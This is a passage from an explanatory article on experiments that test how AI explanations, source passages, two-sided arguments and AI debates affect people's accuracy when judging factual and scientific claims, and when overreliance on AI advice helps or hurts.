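|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
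| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

In the last condition, ChatGPT generated one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against it counted proposed missions as visits and treated having 14 moons as inconsistent with having more than 13. Seeing such a poor argument beside a sound one gives readers a good clue to whether the claim is true.

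Two-sided arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the explanation was right. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If that share is p, then

accuracy with one explanation = 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

accuracy with both sides = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 0.6. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so by this formula two-sided arguments would have produced about 69% accuracy overall, less than either the explanations or the passages. The break-even point is a rough estimate because each condition had only 16 people, but the comparison shows why a remedy for overreliance can make readers less accurate on average. Two-sided arguments would suit difficult or disputed questions better than routine ones.

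### Newer experiments with opposing arguments

Later researchers let the two sides answer each other. They developed these debates mainly to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but a lay reader judging a scientific claim is in a similar position. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a factual claim about the disease over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time.

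Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with the single adviser. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of the single-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of the debates. Among sceptics, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

The single adviser was a weak comparison, however, because few people would use a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Rahman and colleagues' results work out to about 84% accuracy after right advice and 37% after wrong advice. On those figures, a single adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have matched or beaten the debate. A session also took about 11 minutes, several times as long as reading the Wikipedia passages in the 2023 study.

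*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to science communication. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, again assigned the right or wrong side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

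Part of that gain may reflect a low starting point, since guessing would give 50%. The two groups finished about nine points apart, but judging by the percentages, they had only about 90 and 80 members, so the gap could easily be chance. Combining several readers' verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. After a debate, more confident people were more likely to be right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

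Having another model judge the debates does not reliably improve accuracy. Reading them raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Giving readers evidence they can inspect may be a simpler aid than a debate. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people given a wrong answer did best when they had sources and no explanation (31.8% correct, compared with 17.2% with only an explanation). Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people checking claims with an AI system consistently consulted the evidence when it was easy to open. They opened it less often when the system also gave a written explanation, but returned to it if the explanation seemed flawed.

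Researchers still disagree about whether explanations do harm. Explanations increased reliance on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which discusses the same fact-checking study as Warren, reports no more overreliance with explanations than without. The study's participants could easily inspect the evidence in every condition, and their comments suggest that they often used it to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. That may explain the difference, and it suggests putting the relevant passage next to the explanation so readers can compare them without searching.
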